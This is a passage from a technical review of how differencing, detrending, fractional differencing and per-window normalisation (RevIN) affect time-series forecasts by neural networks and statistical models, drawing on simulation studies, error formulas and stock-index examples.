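| Linear stochastic trend, and both near-unit-root processes | Differencing | Mostly not significant, except over the time index | Time index |
| Nonlinear deterministic trend | Differencing | Significant | Raw data |
| Nonlinear stochastic trend | Differencing | Mostly not significant, except over the time index | Time index |
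| Deterministic trend with a break | Detrending | Not significant over differencing | Time index |
| Stochastic trend with a break | Differencing | Not significant over detrending | Time index |

As theory predicts, detrending worked best where the trend was a straight line, and differencing worked best where shocks were permanent. Differencing had only a small lead on stochastic trends, which suggests that many networks trained on raw levels had learned to forecast roughly the latest value plus a constant, much as Sitaula and Opitz's networks later did on the S&P 500. Differencing builds that rule into the forecast, so the network does not have to learn it.

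For the near-unit-root processes, wrongly assuming a unit root barely reduces forecast accuracy. Even at $\phi = 0.97$, it raises the RMSE of the best one-step forecast by only about 0.8%. Qi and Zhang concluded that people who forecast with networks need not worry about the low power of unit-root tests.

They had not expected differencing to work best on the nonlinear deterministic trend, and suggested that their straight-line detrending fit the curve poorly. For a quadratic trend, $ct^2$, the largest residual from a line fitted to the first $T$ values is about $cT^2/6$, at the ends of the sample. By period $1.25T$, the residual is nearly three times as large, far outside the range of the training data. The changes from one period to the next also keep growing, but at period $1.25T$ they are only 25% above their training maximum.

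When the trend had a break, networks given raw data had average errors almost 20% larger than those given either detrended or differenced data. A sudden shift in a series produces one unusual value in its differences, which then return to normal. The raw values stay at the new level, so the network has to keep forecasting there.

### The cost of differencing a trend line

Ord, Hayya and Chan (1977), in *A Note on Trend Removal Methods*, examined the effects of removing a trend by the wrong method. Differencing a straight line with independent disturbances, $y_t = a + bt + u_t$, gives neighbouring changes a correlation of −0.5, which is characteristic of an over-differenced series, and doubles the variance of the disturbances from $\sigma_u^2$ to $2\sigma_u^2$.

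The simplest forecast based on differences is the no-change forecast with drift, $y_T + bh$ for a horizon of $h$ periods. Its error is $u_{T+h} - u_T$, with variance $2\sigma_u^2$. A forecaster who knows the trend line has an error of $u_{T+h}$, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. Over-differencing therefore multiplies the RMSE by $\sqrt{2}$, a 41% increase, because the forecast carries today's temporary disturbance, $u_T$, into the future. Clements and Hendry (2000) showed in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models* that this ratio is the same at every horizon when the parameters are known.

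A network that receives past changes can do better. After an unusually large rise, today's disturbance is probably positive, so the next change will probably be smaller than average. With one past change as input, the best forecast of the next change is

$$b - \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta y_T - b)$$

Adding this to the latest level amounts to averaging the last two values, after adjusting them for the trend. With $p$ past changes, the best forecast averages the last $p+1$ values in the same way, and its error variance is

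$$\sigma_u^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{p+1}\right)$$

One input reduces the variance from $2\sigma_u^2$ to $1.5\sigma_u^2$, and five reduce it to $1.17\sigma_u^2$, which makes the RMSE only 8% higher than for the known trend line. Qi and Zhang's networks had up to five inputs, so in principle they could have recovered most of the loss, but detrending was still significantly better in their simulation.

Differencing has an advantage in bias, the average forecast error, even when a series is already stationary and should not be differenced. In *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias*, West and Lunsford (2025) found that the bias of no-change forecasts of stationary series was generally one-tenth to one-half as large as that of forecasts from an appropriate model of the levels. The errors of successive one-step no-change forecasts are $y_1 - y_0$, $y_2 - y_1$ and so on, so the intermediate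 values cancel in the sum, and the average error after $P$ forecasts is $(y_P - y_0)/P$. A low bias does not imply a low RMSE, however, because large errors of opposite sign also cancel in the average.

### The cost of fitting a line to a random walk

The opposite mistake, fitting a trend line to a random walk, can harm forecasts far more. A random walk does not stay near any fixed line, so a line fitted to $T$ values will usually miss the last one by a wide margin. The size of this error follows from how least squares weights the data.

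For a large sample, the fitted line's endpoint is a weighted sum of all the observations, and the weight on observation $t$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{6t}{T} - 2\right)$$

The weights are negative in the first third of the sample and largest at the end. A shock that arrives a fraction $r$ of the way through the sample remains in every later observation, so its effect on the line's endpoint is its size times the sum of the weights from that point on, which is $1 + 2r - 3r^2$. The last value of the random walk contains the whole shock, so the shock contributes $3r^2 - 2r$ times its size to the gap. The gap therefore includes all of a shock on the last day but none of a shock two-thirds of the way through the sample.

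Since the shocks are independent, their squared contributions add up. With a shock variance of $\sigma^2$, the variance of the gap is approximately

$$\sigma^2 T \int_0^1 (3r^2 - 2r)^2\,dr = \frac{2T}{15}\sigma^2$$

For $T = 200$, the typical gap is $\sqrt{400/15}$, or about 5.2 times the standard deviation of one shock. For the 3,840 days of Sitaula and Opitz's training data, it is about 23 times. If the daily shocks have a standard deviation of 1%, the line would typically miss the final level of those data by about 23%.

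Clements and Hendry derived the mean squared error for a forecast $h$ steps past the end of the sample:

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{2T}{15} + \frac{6h}{5} + \frac{6h^2}{5T}\right)$$

They also derived the error of each model when it is the correct one, allowing for estimated parameters. For 200 observations, their formulas give these ratios of the wrong model's mean squared error to the right model's:

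| Steps ahead | Difference model used on a trend line | Trend line used on a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 28 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

At short horizons, this is a strong argument for differencing when the type of trend is unknown, because wrongly fitting a line harms accuracy much more than wrongly differencing. At 25 steps the two mistakes are about equally harmful, because the random walk's future shocks then make up much of the error with either model. The argument is therefore stronger for next-day forecasts of an index than for forecasts several weeks ahead.

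### Why a network can repair a bad trend line

On series with stochastic trends, Qi and Zhang's detrended networks were mostly not significantly worse than the differenced ones, even though detrending a random walk can be very harmful. This is because their forecasts used the latest residuals as well as the trend line, and the residuals measure how far the series has moved away from that line.

Let the fitted line be $\hat a + \hat b t$ and the residual $z_t = y_t - \hat a - \hat b t$. If the network learns that the next residual will equal the latest one, the forecast of the next level is

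$$\hat a + \hat b(t+1) + z_t = y_t + \hat b$$

The line's height cancels, leaving the latest level plus the estimated slope, so a gap of 5.2 shocks does almost no harm. With 200 observations, the slope has a standard error of about 0.08 shocks, which would raise the one-step RMSE by only 0.3%.

This rule is useful for the network to learn because the residuals of a detrended random walk have large positive autocorrelations at the first few lags, as Ord and colleagues showed. Clements and Hendry found a similar improvement in linear models of UK national income from 1870 to 1993. A plain trend line was the least accurate of their four models at horizons of up to 50 years, but a trend model that also included the previous value was competitive with the models in differences.

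Detrending is an incomplete repair if the network learns that the series is pulled slightly towards the trend line. Such a pull seems to exist in the training sample because the line is fitted through the middle of the path, so the series must keep crossing it. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that detrending a random walk creates an apparent cycle with a period of about 0.83 times the sample length. With 200 observations, the cycle would be about 166 observations long, but it is not a property of the random walk and does not help forecast later values.

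If a network multiplies the latest residual by 0.95 instead of 1, a residual of 5.2 shocks would add an error of 0.26 shocks and raise the one-step RMSE by about 3%. The typical residual keeps growing after the line is fitted, reaching about 10 shocks fifty periods after a 200-period training sample. The same coefficient would then raise the RMSE by about 12%.

Residuals of that size are also unlike the typical training input. The typical residual in the training sample is only about 3.7 shocks, so by the end of the test period the network may receive inputs nearly three times as large. Detrending a random walk therefore reduces the shift between training and test data but does not remove it. Differencing does remove it, because the changes in a random walk have the same distribution throughout.

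### Time as the only input

A network given only the time index cannot use the latest level or residual to correct its forecast. It fits a curve to the training path and extends it. On a random walk, this curve has the same weakness as a fitted line. Qi and Zhang found that the time index gave considerably larger errors than the other treatments on the near-unit-root processes, especially in the test period.

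A close fit to the training data is no evidence that the date will help predict later values. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang found that when a random walk without drift is regressed on time, time appears to explain about 44% of its variance, regardless of the sample length. Conventional tests for a trend were also strongly biased towards finding one.

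The time index ranked third of four on the linear deterministic trend, behind detrending and differencing, although it should have suited that series, for which the correct forecast is a straight line in $t$. Qi and Zhang did not analyse why, but the sigmoid units are a likely reason. The network learned from periods 1 to 200 and forecast periods 226 to 250, and a sum of sigmoid curves eventually flattens outside its training range.

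Period 250 lies about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean of the training periods. At that point, even the nearly straight function $10\tanh(x/10)$ has flattened enough to fall below a straight line by about three periods' growth. An ordinary regression line does not flatten, so detrending leaves the extrapolation to the regression. The network then forecasts only the residuals, whose range does not change when the trend really is linear.

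Raw data gave the worst results on this process. Larger networks can have the same problem. *Time Series Forecasting Using LSTM Networks* (2020) trained an LSTM on a line of 200 values rising from 0 to 0.5. Given the raw values in windows of 20, the LSTM failed to forecast much above 0.5 across ten sets of starting weights. An LSTM given the increments in a symbolic code did forecast beyond the training range. The paper warns that ordinary differencing also removes a linear trend but generally amplifies noise.

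### US GNP

Qi and Zhang then repeated the comparison on the logarithm of US real GNP from the first quarter of 1947 to the third quarter of 2001. They trained on the first 169 quarters, used 25 for validation and tested on the last 25, from the third quarter of 1995.

Differencing gave the lowest error, followed by raw data, the time index and detrending. Compared with raw data, differencing reduced the RMSE by 22–25% and the MAE by 10–21%, depending on the forecasting horizon. The larger reduction in RMSE suggests that the network trained on raw data made some very large errors.

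Detrending gave the least accurate forecasts, although it had given the most accurate ones on the simulated data with a straight-line trend. US growth slowed after the early 1970s, so a line fitted mainly to the earlier decades was probably too high by the late 1990s. A forecast based on differences starts from the latest level, so such a change in the trend affects it much less.

The ranking was the same for horizons of two years, four years and the whole test period. But these horizons overlap and come from a single series, so the agreement adds little independent evidence. The test period was also mostly one long expansion, with a recession only at its very end.

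### Should forecasters always difference?

Qi and Zhang write in their abstract that differencing "often gives meritorious results", but in their conclusion they call it "always the best approach", whether or not a series has a unit root. Their results contradict the stronger claim, because detrending ranked first for two of the eight processes and was significantly better for one of them. They argue that forecasters will rarely meet the case where differencing is clearly worse, because most real series are nonlinear or stochastic.

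They saw their advice as complementing that of Franses and Kleibergen (1996), who compared linear models with and without a unit root on Nelson and Plosser's 14 US series in *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data*. The unit-root model was regularly preferable across various sample sizes and forecast horizons.

Other work on linear models favours testing for a unit root first. In *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, Diebold and Kilian (1999) simulated linear trends with disturbances whose coefficient $\phi$ ranged from 0.5 to 1. They compared always differencing, never differencing, and differencing unless a Dickey-Fuller test rejects a unit root. Testing first was at least as accurate as always differencing for almost all sample sizes and horizons.

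The low power of the test does little harm in this setting. When $\phi$ is close to 1, the test usually fails to reject and the forecaster differences the series, which reduces accuracy only slightly and may improve it. When $\phi$ is 0.5, the test usually rejects, and the forecaster avoids the loss from over-differencing. Diebold and Kilian describe differencing as insurance against badly estimated models in levels. Differencing is most useful for this purpose in small samples, where an estimated $\phi$ can exceed 1 and produce an explosive forecast.

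Whether differencing helps could depend on the size of the sample. Qi and Zhang trained on 200 values, while studies of daily indices often have thousands. In Diebold and Kilian's simulations based on the Dow Jones index, with $\phi = 0.99$, using a unit-root test to decide whether to difference was better than never differencing for samples of fewer than 600 days. With more data, the model fitted to undifferenced data was slightly better at long horizons. However, that model was linear and had the correct form, so it could extend the trend without the flattening that affects a sigmoid network. Neither study used a unit-root test to choose a network's inputs.

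Drift also matters more for GNP than for a stock index, where it hardly affects next-day forecasts. Diebold and Kilian's parameters for quarterly GNP are an average rise of 0.65% and a shock of 0.99%, so leaving out the drift raises the one-step RMSE of a random-walk forecast by about 20%. A network can therefore beat the no-change forecast on series like GNP merely by learning the average change, which differencing makes easy.

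Qi and Zhang compared their networks only with one another, so their study does not show whether any network beat the no-change forecast. On the simulated random walk with drift, differencing improved the forecasts by reducing avoidable error, not by helping the network find a pattern in the shocks.

Qi and Zhang acknowledged that they had used simple processes, one set of parameters and a single real series, and called for tests on more data. Their advice to difference the data is reasonable for next-day forecasts of a stock index, because the log level is at least close to having a unit root, and differencing such a series does little harm even if it has none. The advice is doubtful as a rule for every series, and *Do Stationarity Transformations Actually Improve Time Series Forecasts?* (2026) found that differencing raised forecast error on average while detrending lowered it.

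## A 2026 experiment on whether stationarity transformations help

Qi and Zhang's advice to difference every series came from work with small neural networks. Malla and Hu (2026), in *Do stationarity transformations improve time series forecasts?*, studied the same question with five other kinds of forecasting model and reached almost the opposite conclusion. Routine differencing gave the worst forecasts of the rules they compared. Their study includes no neural network and no stock index, so its relevance to networks depends on why differencing did badly.

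### Eighteen processes and ten treatments

Malla and Hu simulated 18 processes, each with 220 weekly values:

- two stationary series
- three deterministic trends, one of them with a yearly cycle
- two random walks, one with drift
- three near-unit-root series, with $\phi$ of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99
- two long-memory series, in which shocks fade very slowly
- a seasonal unit root, where each value is the value of 52 weeks earlier plus a shock
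- a fixed yearly cycle
- two series with a break halfway through
- two series whose variance changes

They count eight of these as stochastic trends, but first differencing is the textbook treatment only for the two random walks. The near-unit-root and long-memory series are stationary, and the series with a seasonal unit root needs seasonal differencing, which subtracts the value recorded a year earlier.

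The experiment gave the models each series either unchanged or after one of nine transformations. Three were first, seasonal and fractional differencing. Two more were straight-line detrending and STL, a more flexible detrending method that estimates a trend alongside a seasonal cycle. Another two were the logarithm and the Box-Cox transformation, a family of power functions that includes the logarithm. The last two combined the logarithm with first or seasonal differencing.

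The five models were an autoregression (a linear function of up to five past values), ARIMA, exponential smoothing, an unobserved-components model and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees. Each model forecast the last 4, 12 or 24 weeks of each series. Malla and Hu converted every forecast back to the original scale and scored it by MASE. With 13 simulated series per process, the experiment should have produced 35,100 forecasts, but one model failed to fit once, leaving 35,099.

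### The averages and what drives them

| Treatment | Mean MASE | Change from no transformation |
|---|---|---|
| STL detrending | 1.764 | −0.220 |
| Linear detrending | 1.811 | −0.173 |
| Seasonal differencing | 1.841 | −0.143 |
| No transformation | 1.984 | – |
| Fractional differencing | 2.061 | +0.077 |
| First differencing | 2.065 | +0.081 |
| Logarithm, then seasonal differencing | 2.216 | +0.232 |
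| Logarithm | 2.226 | +0.242 |
| Box-Cox | 2.227 | +0.242 |
| Logarithm, then first differencing | 2.346 | +0.362 |

First differencing raised the average error by about 4%. Every change except the one from STL detrending was statistically significant, but the test treated the 3,510 pairs of forecasts per treatment as independent. They come from only 234 simulated series, each used 15 times, so the true uncertainty is larger.

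The average also depends heavily on which processes Malla and Hu included. First differencing raised the MASE from 3.02 to 4.06 on the seasonal unit root and from 3.32 to 4.34 on the fixed yearly cycle. None of the five models had a component for a yearly cycle. The averages for the other 16 processes work out to about 1.84 with no transformation and 1.80 with first differencing, so on those processes differencing slightly reduces the average error instead of raising it. A stock index has no yearly cycle of comparable strength.

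The worst treatment in the table, the logarithm followed by first differencing, is the same as the log return. This result is only weak evidence against forecasting an index from its returns, because the simulated series are very unlike an index. Most have shocks of constant size, so taking logarithms makes their variance uneven. Some also take zero or negative values, so Malla and Hu had to add a constant before taking the logarithm. A straight line becomes a curve in logarithms, which may be why the logarithm raised the MASE on deterministic trends from 2.79 to 3.54. An index is always positive and its moves grow roughly with its level, so log returns suit it.

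Malla and Hu also checked whether more stationary series gave better forecasts. They scored each transformed series by how far unit-root and stationarity tests agreed that it had no trend left. Differencing removed the trend by this measure, but trend stationarity was only weakly associated with forecast accuracy. White noise is stationary but unpredictable, so there is no reason to expect a close link.

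### Random walks and models that difference internally

Most surprisingly, differencing did not reduce forecast error on the two random walks, where theory recommends it. The mean MASE was 2.46 for untransformed data and 2.51 for differenced data.

Most of the models already allow for permanent shocks. Malla and Hu used ARIMA(2,1,2), where the middle number means the model itself differences the data once. Exponential smoothing can put nearly all its weight on the latest value and add a slope. The unobserved-components model has a level that follows a random walk, and the autoregression can estimate a coefficient close to 1. Given raw data, all four can come close to the right forecast, which is the latest value plus the drift.

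Differencing beforehand therefore helps these models little and can make their forecasts worse. ARIMA then differences the series a second time. Exponential smoothing and the unobserved-components model may find a trend in the changes, which becomes a curve when the changes are summed back into levels.

Gradient boosting is the exception because its forecasts are sums of constants learned from training outcomes, which cannot follow a series far beyond its training range. Differencing should help it on a random walk, but the published averages for each class of process pool all five models, so losses for the other four could hide a gain for gradient boosting.

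On a random walk without drift, the no-change forecast's MASE, averaged over the weeks of each test period, is about 1.54 for 4 weeks, 2.44 for 12 and 3.36 for 24, with a mean of 2.44. Malla and Hu's description of a MASE below 1 as beating the naive benchmark therefore does not hold at these horizons. No method has a lower expected MASE on this process than the no-change forecast. If the shocks have a standard deviation of 1, a forecaster who knew the drift of the other random walk would average 2.34, so the best attainable mean for the two processes is about 2.39.

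The scores of 2.46 and 2.51 are slightly worse than that. Linear detrending scored 2.31, which is better than the best possible forecast would do on average, so at least some of its lead must be luck from testing on only 26 simulated series. The experiment gives no reason to detrend a random walk.

An earlier version of the study reported far greater harm. It used the symmetric percentage error, which runs from 0 to 2, and found that first differencing raised the average error from 0.14 to 0.95. On a random walk, the error was 1.53, compared with 0.31 for untransformed data. That version attributed the harm to small errors that accumulate when forecast changes are added up. Accumulation cannot explain such a large gap, because a model that forecast changes of zero would reproduce the no-change forecast. A more likely cause is a mistake in the starting level, which anyone who trains a network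 on changes can make. The July 2026 version adds the forecast changes to the last training value, warns that a wrong reference value causes a systematic error in level, and finds a far smaller penalty.

### Fractional differencing

Full differencing subtracts the whole of the previous value. Fractional differencing subtracts part of it, along with smaller parts of many earlier values:

$$z_t = y_t + w_1 y_{t-1} + w_2 y_{t-2} + \dots, \qquad w_k = w_{k-1}\,\frac{k-1-d}{k}, \quad w_0 = 1$$

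The order $d$ sets the strength. At $d = 0$ the series stays as it is, and at $d = 1$ the formula gives ordinary changes. These are the first weights for $d = 0.4$ and $d = 1$:

| Order | $y_t$ | $y_{t-1}$ | $y_{t-2}$ | $y_{t-3}$ | $y_{t-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d = 0.4$ | 1 | −0.4 | −0.12 | −0.064 | −0.042 |
| $d = 1$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For fractional orders, the weights shrink slowly, in proportion to $k^{-(1+d)}$, and never reach zero. Verma and colleagues give the usual argument for this method, that slow movements may help predict later values and full differencing would destroy them.

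A random walk illustrates what "memory" means here, because every shock stays in the level permanently. After full differencing, a shock appears in only one value. After fractional differencing with $d = 0.4$, its effect over time is the running sum of the differencing weights: 1, then 0.6, 0.48, 0.416 and 0.37. About 11% of the shock remains after a hundred periods.

Memory in this sense does not imply predictive power. The next step of a random walk is independent of all earlier shocks, so retaining 11% of an old shock in the transformed series does not help predict where the walk will go. Fractional differencing can improve a forecast only if the distant past influences the future, and there is little evidence that it does for the level of a stock index.

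In Malla and Hu's experiment, fractional differencing had an average MASE of 2.061, almost the same as first differencing. On the two random walks it did worse than no transformation, scoring 2.72 against 2.46. It did slightly worse even on the long-memory series, the kind statisticians designed it for, scoring 1.00 against 0.98.

However, the random-walk result does not test fractional differencing fairly, because Malla and Hu estimated the differencing order $d$ from each series but capped it at 0.49. Fractional differencing turns a random walk into a series of order $1 - d$, which is stationary only if $1 - d$ is below 0.5. The transformed random walks kept an order of at least 0.51, so they could not become stationary.

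A common way to choose $d$ in finance is to take the smallest value at which the ADF test rejects a unit root. Gajda and Walasek (2020), in *Fractional differentiation and its use in machine learning*, credit López de Prado with the idea of balancing no differencing against full differencing, and apply it to four stock indices. But the ADF rule works poorly on later data. Egger and Linger (2026), in *StaFIR*, tried it on daily log prices of the S&P 500, the euro-dollar exchange rate, a credit index and Bitcoin, choosing $d$ on one stretch of data and examining the next. Only 38% of the later stretches passed the ADF test, and the estimated order that remained was 0.82, compared with 0.96 for the raw prices and −0.04 for ordinary changes. The smallest value that passes does so only narrowly, so a slightly different sample can easily fail.

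Fractional differencing is better justified for volatility, the size of price moves, because shocks to volatility do fade slowly. Egger and Linger used a linear model to forecast the volatility of the same four markets 1 to 80 days ahead. Their filter, which is related to fractional differencing but more flexible, lowered the average forecast loss by 0.8% to 3.3% compared with untransformed data. It did not clearly beat fractional differencing with $d$ fixed at 0.5. In a second experiment, where the model forecast each horizon directly, untransformed data did better.

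### Choosing by a test or by held-out error

If no single treatment suits every series, a forecaster needs a way of choosing. Malla and Hu measured each rule's regret, the gap between the MASE of the treatment it chose and that of the best treatment in hindsight. Since untransformed data had a mean MASE of 1.984 and a regret of 0.847, perfect choices would have averaged about 1.14, and the other means follow:

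| Rule | Regret | Implied mean MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Choose by held-out error | 0.370 | 1.51 |
| Choose by unit-root tests | 0.652 | 1.79 |
| Never transform | 0.847 | 1.98 |
| Always difference | 0.927 | 2.06 |

(One passage in the paper ranks routine differencing ahead of no transformation, but the table of regrets has them in this order.)

The test rule differenced a series when the ADF test did not reject a unit root and the KPSS test rejected stationarity. It detrended a series when the tests suggested it was stationary around a trend, and otherwise left it unchanged. Calculated the same way, the regret from always using STL detrending would have been about 0.63, so the tests were no better than a well-chosen fixed rule on these series.

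Choosing by held-out error looks much better than either, but two features of the design favour it. First, the rule chose the treatment with the lowest error over the shortest test horizon, four weeks, and Malla and Hu describe no separate validation block. Those four weeks are also part of the 12-week and 24-week test periods. The choice therefore depended on some of the outcomes being forecast, which a forecaster would not have in practice.

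The problem is worse at the four-week horizon. If the rule averaged errors over the five models, as the hindsight benchmark did, it always chose the same treatment as the benchmark there, so its regret was zero by construction. All the regret would then come from the two longer horizons, where it would average about 0.56. If so, the best treatment over four weeks was often not the best over 12 or 24 weeks.

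The held-out rule also had the advantage of choosing from all ten treatments, while the test rule could choose only differencing, detrending or no transformation. On the seasonal unit root, seasonal differencing had a MASE of 0.44, and the test rule's best option had 3.02. On the fixed yearly cycle, the figures were 0.94 and 3.32. Those two gaps alone add about 0.28 to the test rule's average regret over 18 processes, as much as its whole deficit against the held-out rule. A fair comparison would give both rules the same options and have them choose using data that end before the test period.

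Diebold and Kilian, who defend testing before differencing, did not consider held-out error. They ran 20,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with samples of 25 to 1,000 values and horizons of 1 to 100 periods. Where the two studies overlap, they agree that testing did better than routine differencing. Malla and Hu's test rule also did better than no transformation, as testing did over much of Diebold and Kilian's range.

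Diebold and Kilian's simulations suited the Dickey-Fuller test, because the only unknown about each series was whether it had a unit root. Malla and Hu's collection has cycles, breaks and changing variances, and a unit-root test isn't useful for dealing with these. Diebold and Kilian also stress that the best forecasting model need not be the true one. Differencing a series that has no unit root can improve forecasts in small samples, so a more powerful test could make them worse. They suggest tuning the test's 5% threshold to forecast accuracy, which is already a step towards deciding whether to difference based on forecast results.

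Other evidence for held-out selection is favourable but modest. In *Benchmarking nonstationary time series prediction*, Salles (2019) used 262 real series, many from forecasting competitions. Suitable transformations improved accuracy by more than 30% for 130 of them, and a validation phase generally picked one of the five best transformations for a given series. In *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, Inoue and Kilian give an argument for using information criteria instead. Under suitable conditions, these criteria select the best approximating model as the sample grows, but the result requires stationary series, which excludes the level of an index.

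In the earlier version of their study, Malla and Hu recommend forecasting the latest two or three held-out windows with each treatment and keeping the treatment with the lowest error, which is sounder than the procedure they tested. For a 220-week series and a 24-week forecast, the last of these windows would be weeks 173 to 196, so weeks 197 to 220 would stay unused until the final test.

### The value of a true unit root at longer horizons

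Malla and Hu's random walks might suggest that it never matters whether a forecaster imposes a unit root. *Forecasting unstable processes* (2006) measures the effect with more precision, using 1,000 simulated series of 400 values per process. It fits linear autoregressions to each series twice, once freely and once with the constraint that the series has a unit root. The table gives the change in RMSE from imposing the constraint:

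| Steps ahead | True root 1 | True root 0.99 | True root 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3% | −0.1% | +0.9% |
| 10 | −2.3% | −0.4% | +8.9% |
| 30 | −3.4% | +3.3% | +28.9% |
| 60 | −2.7% | +10.2% | +45.6% |

When a series has a unit root, imposing it always improves the forecast, and by more at 30 steps than at one. An unconstrained estimate of the root usually falls slightly below 1, which pulls the forecast towards the mean, and this effect compounds with each step. The improvement is still small, because a linear model with 300 or more observations estimates the root well. Imposing a unit root on a series that doesn't have one increases the error much more at long horizons, unless the true root is very close to 1.

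The paper also reports results for six Taiwanese economic series. Imposing a unit root lowered the RMSE for the exchange rate against the US dollar by about 5% at one quarter ahead and 30% at 20 quarters, but it raised the error for gross domestic product and interest rates at every horizon. The exchange rate is the closest of the six to a stock index, since both are market prices. But it is only one series, and its long-horizon forecasts overlap heavily.

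### Reconciling the results with Qi and Zhang

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. This table compares them on the kinds of series that both include:

| Series | Qi and Zhang's networks | Malla and Hu: none | Differencing | Linear detrending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic trend | Raw data worst; detrending best on a straight line, differencing on a curve | 2.79 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
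| Break | Raw data clearly worse than differencing or detrending when a deterministic trend breaks | 1.56 | 1.17 | 1.24 |
| Random walk | Differencing best, mostly by insignificant margins | 2.46 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
| Near-unit root | Differencing best, mostly by insignificant margins | 2.25 | 2.45 | 2.24 |

Malla and Hu found that differencing reduced forecast error on deterministic trends and breaks by about a quarter compared with untransformed data. They write that differencing a deterministic trend worsens accuracy, but their averages show this only relative to detrending. On random walks, both studies found that errors differed little between raw and differenced data.

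The two studies disagree about near-unit roots mainly because their forecast horizons differ. Qi and Zhang's networks forecast the next value from the latest ones, and at one step, wrongly assuming a unit root adds very little error. Malla and Hu forecast up to 24 weeks from a single date. With $\phi = 0.90$ and known parameters, the no-change forecast's RMSE is about 3% above the best forecast's at one step but 36% above it at 24 steps. Two of Malla and Hu's three near-unit-root processes also had a root of 0.95 or lower, well below any plausible value for a daily index.

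The choice of processes explains most of the remaining difference between the results. All eight of Qi and Zhang's processes had a trend or were close to having a unit root. Malla and Hu added stationary and seasonal series, for which nobody would recommend first differencing. Always differencing is therefore a reasonable rule for Qi and Zhang's processes but a poor one for Malla and Hu's, so the two results don't conflict.

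### What applies to neural networks

The finding that differencing hardly matters on a random walk applies only to models that can difference internally. A network without a shortcut from input to output has to learn from examples to follow the latest level.

*Macroeconomic Data Transformations Matter* gives a more general reason for treating the two kinds of model differently. It argues that preprocessing changes a machine-learning method's regularisation, meaning the pull towards simpler functions that the user sets or that training produces unintentionally. Ordinary least squares has no such pull, so it gives identical forecasts from $(y_t, y_{t-1})$ and $(y_t, \Delta y_t)$, which contain the same information.

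A network whose weights stay small, however, tends to forecast too close to the training mean when trained on levels, and too close to no change when trained on changes. In Sitaula and Opitz's S&P 500 data, the index ended more than 4,000 points above its training mean. Shrinking that distance by 1% would lower the forecast by over 40 points, nearly as much as a typical day's error. Shrinking a forecast change of 10 points by 1% would move the forecast by only a tenth of a point.

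Of Malla and Hu's models, gradient boosting is the most similar to a network whose output has a ceiling, so its separate results would be the best guide. They would still be indirect evidence, because tree predictions flatten abruptly at the edge of the training range, while the recurrent networks' predictions in the S&P 500 experiment stayed close to the latest index level well beyond it.

They argue that a treatment should be judged by forecast error on the original scale, not by whether the series passes a test, and this does apply to networks. Their recommendation to choose on held-out data also applies, but it can mislead when an index is rising. The index is then usually lower in the validation period than in the test period, so a network trained on raw levels may do well in validation and fail later, as the LSTM of Kamalov and colleagues did. Held-out selection can therefore favour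 raw levels even if they would fail in the test period. Using several forecast dates spread over a long validation period reduces that risk but does not remove it.

The dispute between testing first and always differencing matters little in practice for a stock index. The ADF test seldom rejects a unit root in log levels, so both rules lead to differencing in most samples.

Malla and Hu see a parallel between their results and work on Transformers, networks that learn how strongly each point in a window should influence the others. *Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) reports that, after training on series made stationary, these networks produced nearly the same pattern of influences for quite different series. The paper calls this over-stationarisation and attributes weaker forecasts to it. The parallel is loose because the Transformers lost information that distinguishes one window from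 another, such as its level and spread, whereas Malla and Hu's simpler models lost accuracy mainly on yearly cycles and series that return to a mean.

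## Normalising each input window inside the network

Many recent forecasting networks receive the series in levels, normalise each input window using its own mean and standard deviation, and reverse the normalisation on the forecast. The networks in *Non-stationary Transformers* lost each window's level and spread because this step is designed to remove them.

The best-known method of normalising each input window is reversible instance normalisation (RevIN). *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting Against Distribution Shift* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as a general remedy for data whose mean and variance change over time. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, March 2026) examined which of its components matter and disputed the claim that it solves distribution shift.

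### From index levels to a familiar input

Let the window hold $L$ levels, $x_1$ to $x_L$. RevIN first computes their mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu_x = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} x_i, \qquad \sigma_x = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(x_i-\mu_x)^2}$$

It then rescales each level and passes the result to the network $f$:

$$\tilde x_i = \alpha\,\frac{x_i-\mu_x}{\sigma_x} + \beta$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ form what Kim and colleagues call a learnable affine transformation. Training sets them once, and they stay the same for every window. The last step reverses everything:

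$$\hat y = \sigma_x\,\frac{f(\tilde x)-\beta}{\alpha} + \mu_x$$

*RevIN*, the code that Kim and colleagues published, calculates a mean and standard deviation for each variable in each window. It uses only past values, so no information about later levels leaks into the forecast.

Suppose that a network's training levels had a mean of 2,000 points, a standard deviation of 800 and a maximum of 4,500, and that the index has since climbed above 6,000. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a window of five days looks like this:

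| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index level | 6,000 | 6,050 | 6,020 | 6,100 | 6,130 |
| Scaled by the training data | 5.00 | 5.06 | 5.03 | 5.13 | 5.16 |
| Scaled by the window | −1.10 | −0.18 | −0.74 | 0.74 | 1.29 |

The highest training level is 3.13 on the training-set scale, so all five values in the middle row are higher than any the network learned from. The values in the bottom row are ordinary, since a training window of 1,200, 1,210, 1,204, 1,220 and 1,226 points would have produced the same five numbers. This is because each level in that window is one fifth of the corresponding level in the table.

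The network therefore gives the same output for both windows. If that output is 1.40, the forecast for the recent window is 6,060 + 1.40 × 54.3, or about 6,136 points. The forecast for the old window is about 1,227. Each forecast is 0.1% above the latest level in its window.

Adding 500 points to every level in the window adds 500 points to the forecast, and doubling every level doubles the forecast. The scaled values in a five-day window can never exceed 1.79 in absolute value, however the index moves. Even a network with bounded hidden units can follow the index upwards, because the upper limit on its forecast now moves with each window.

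### The 2026 ablation

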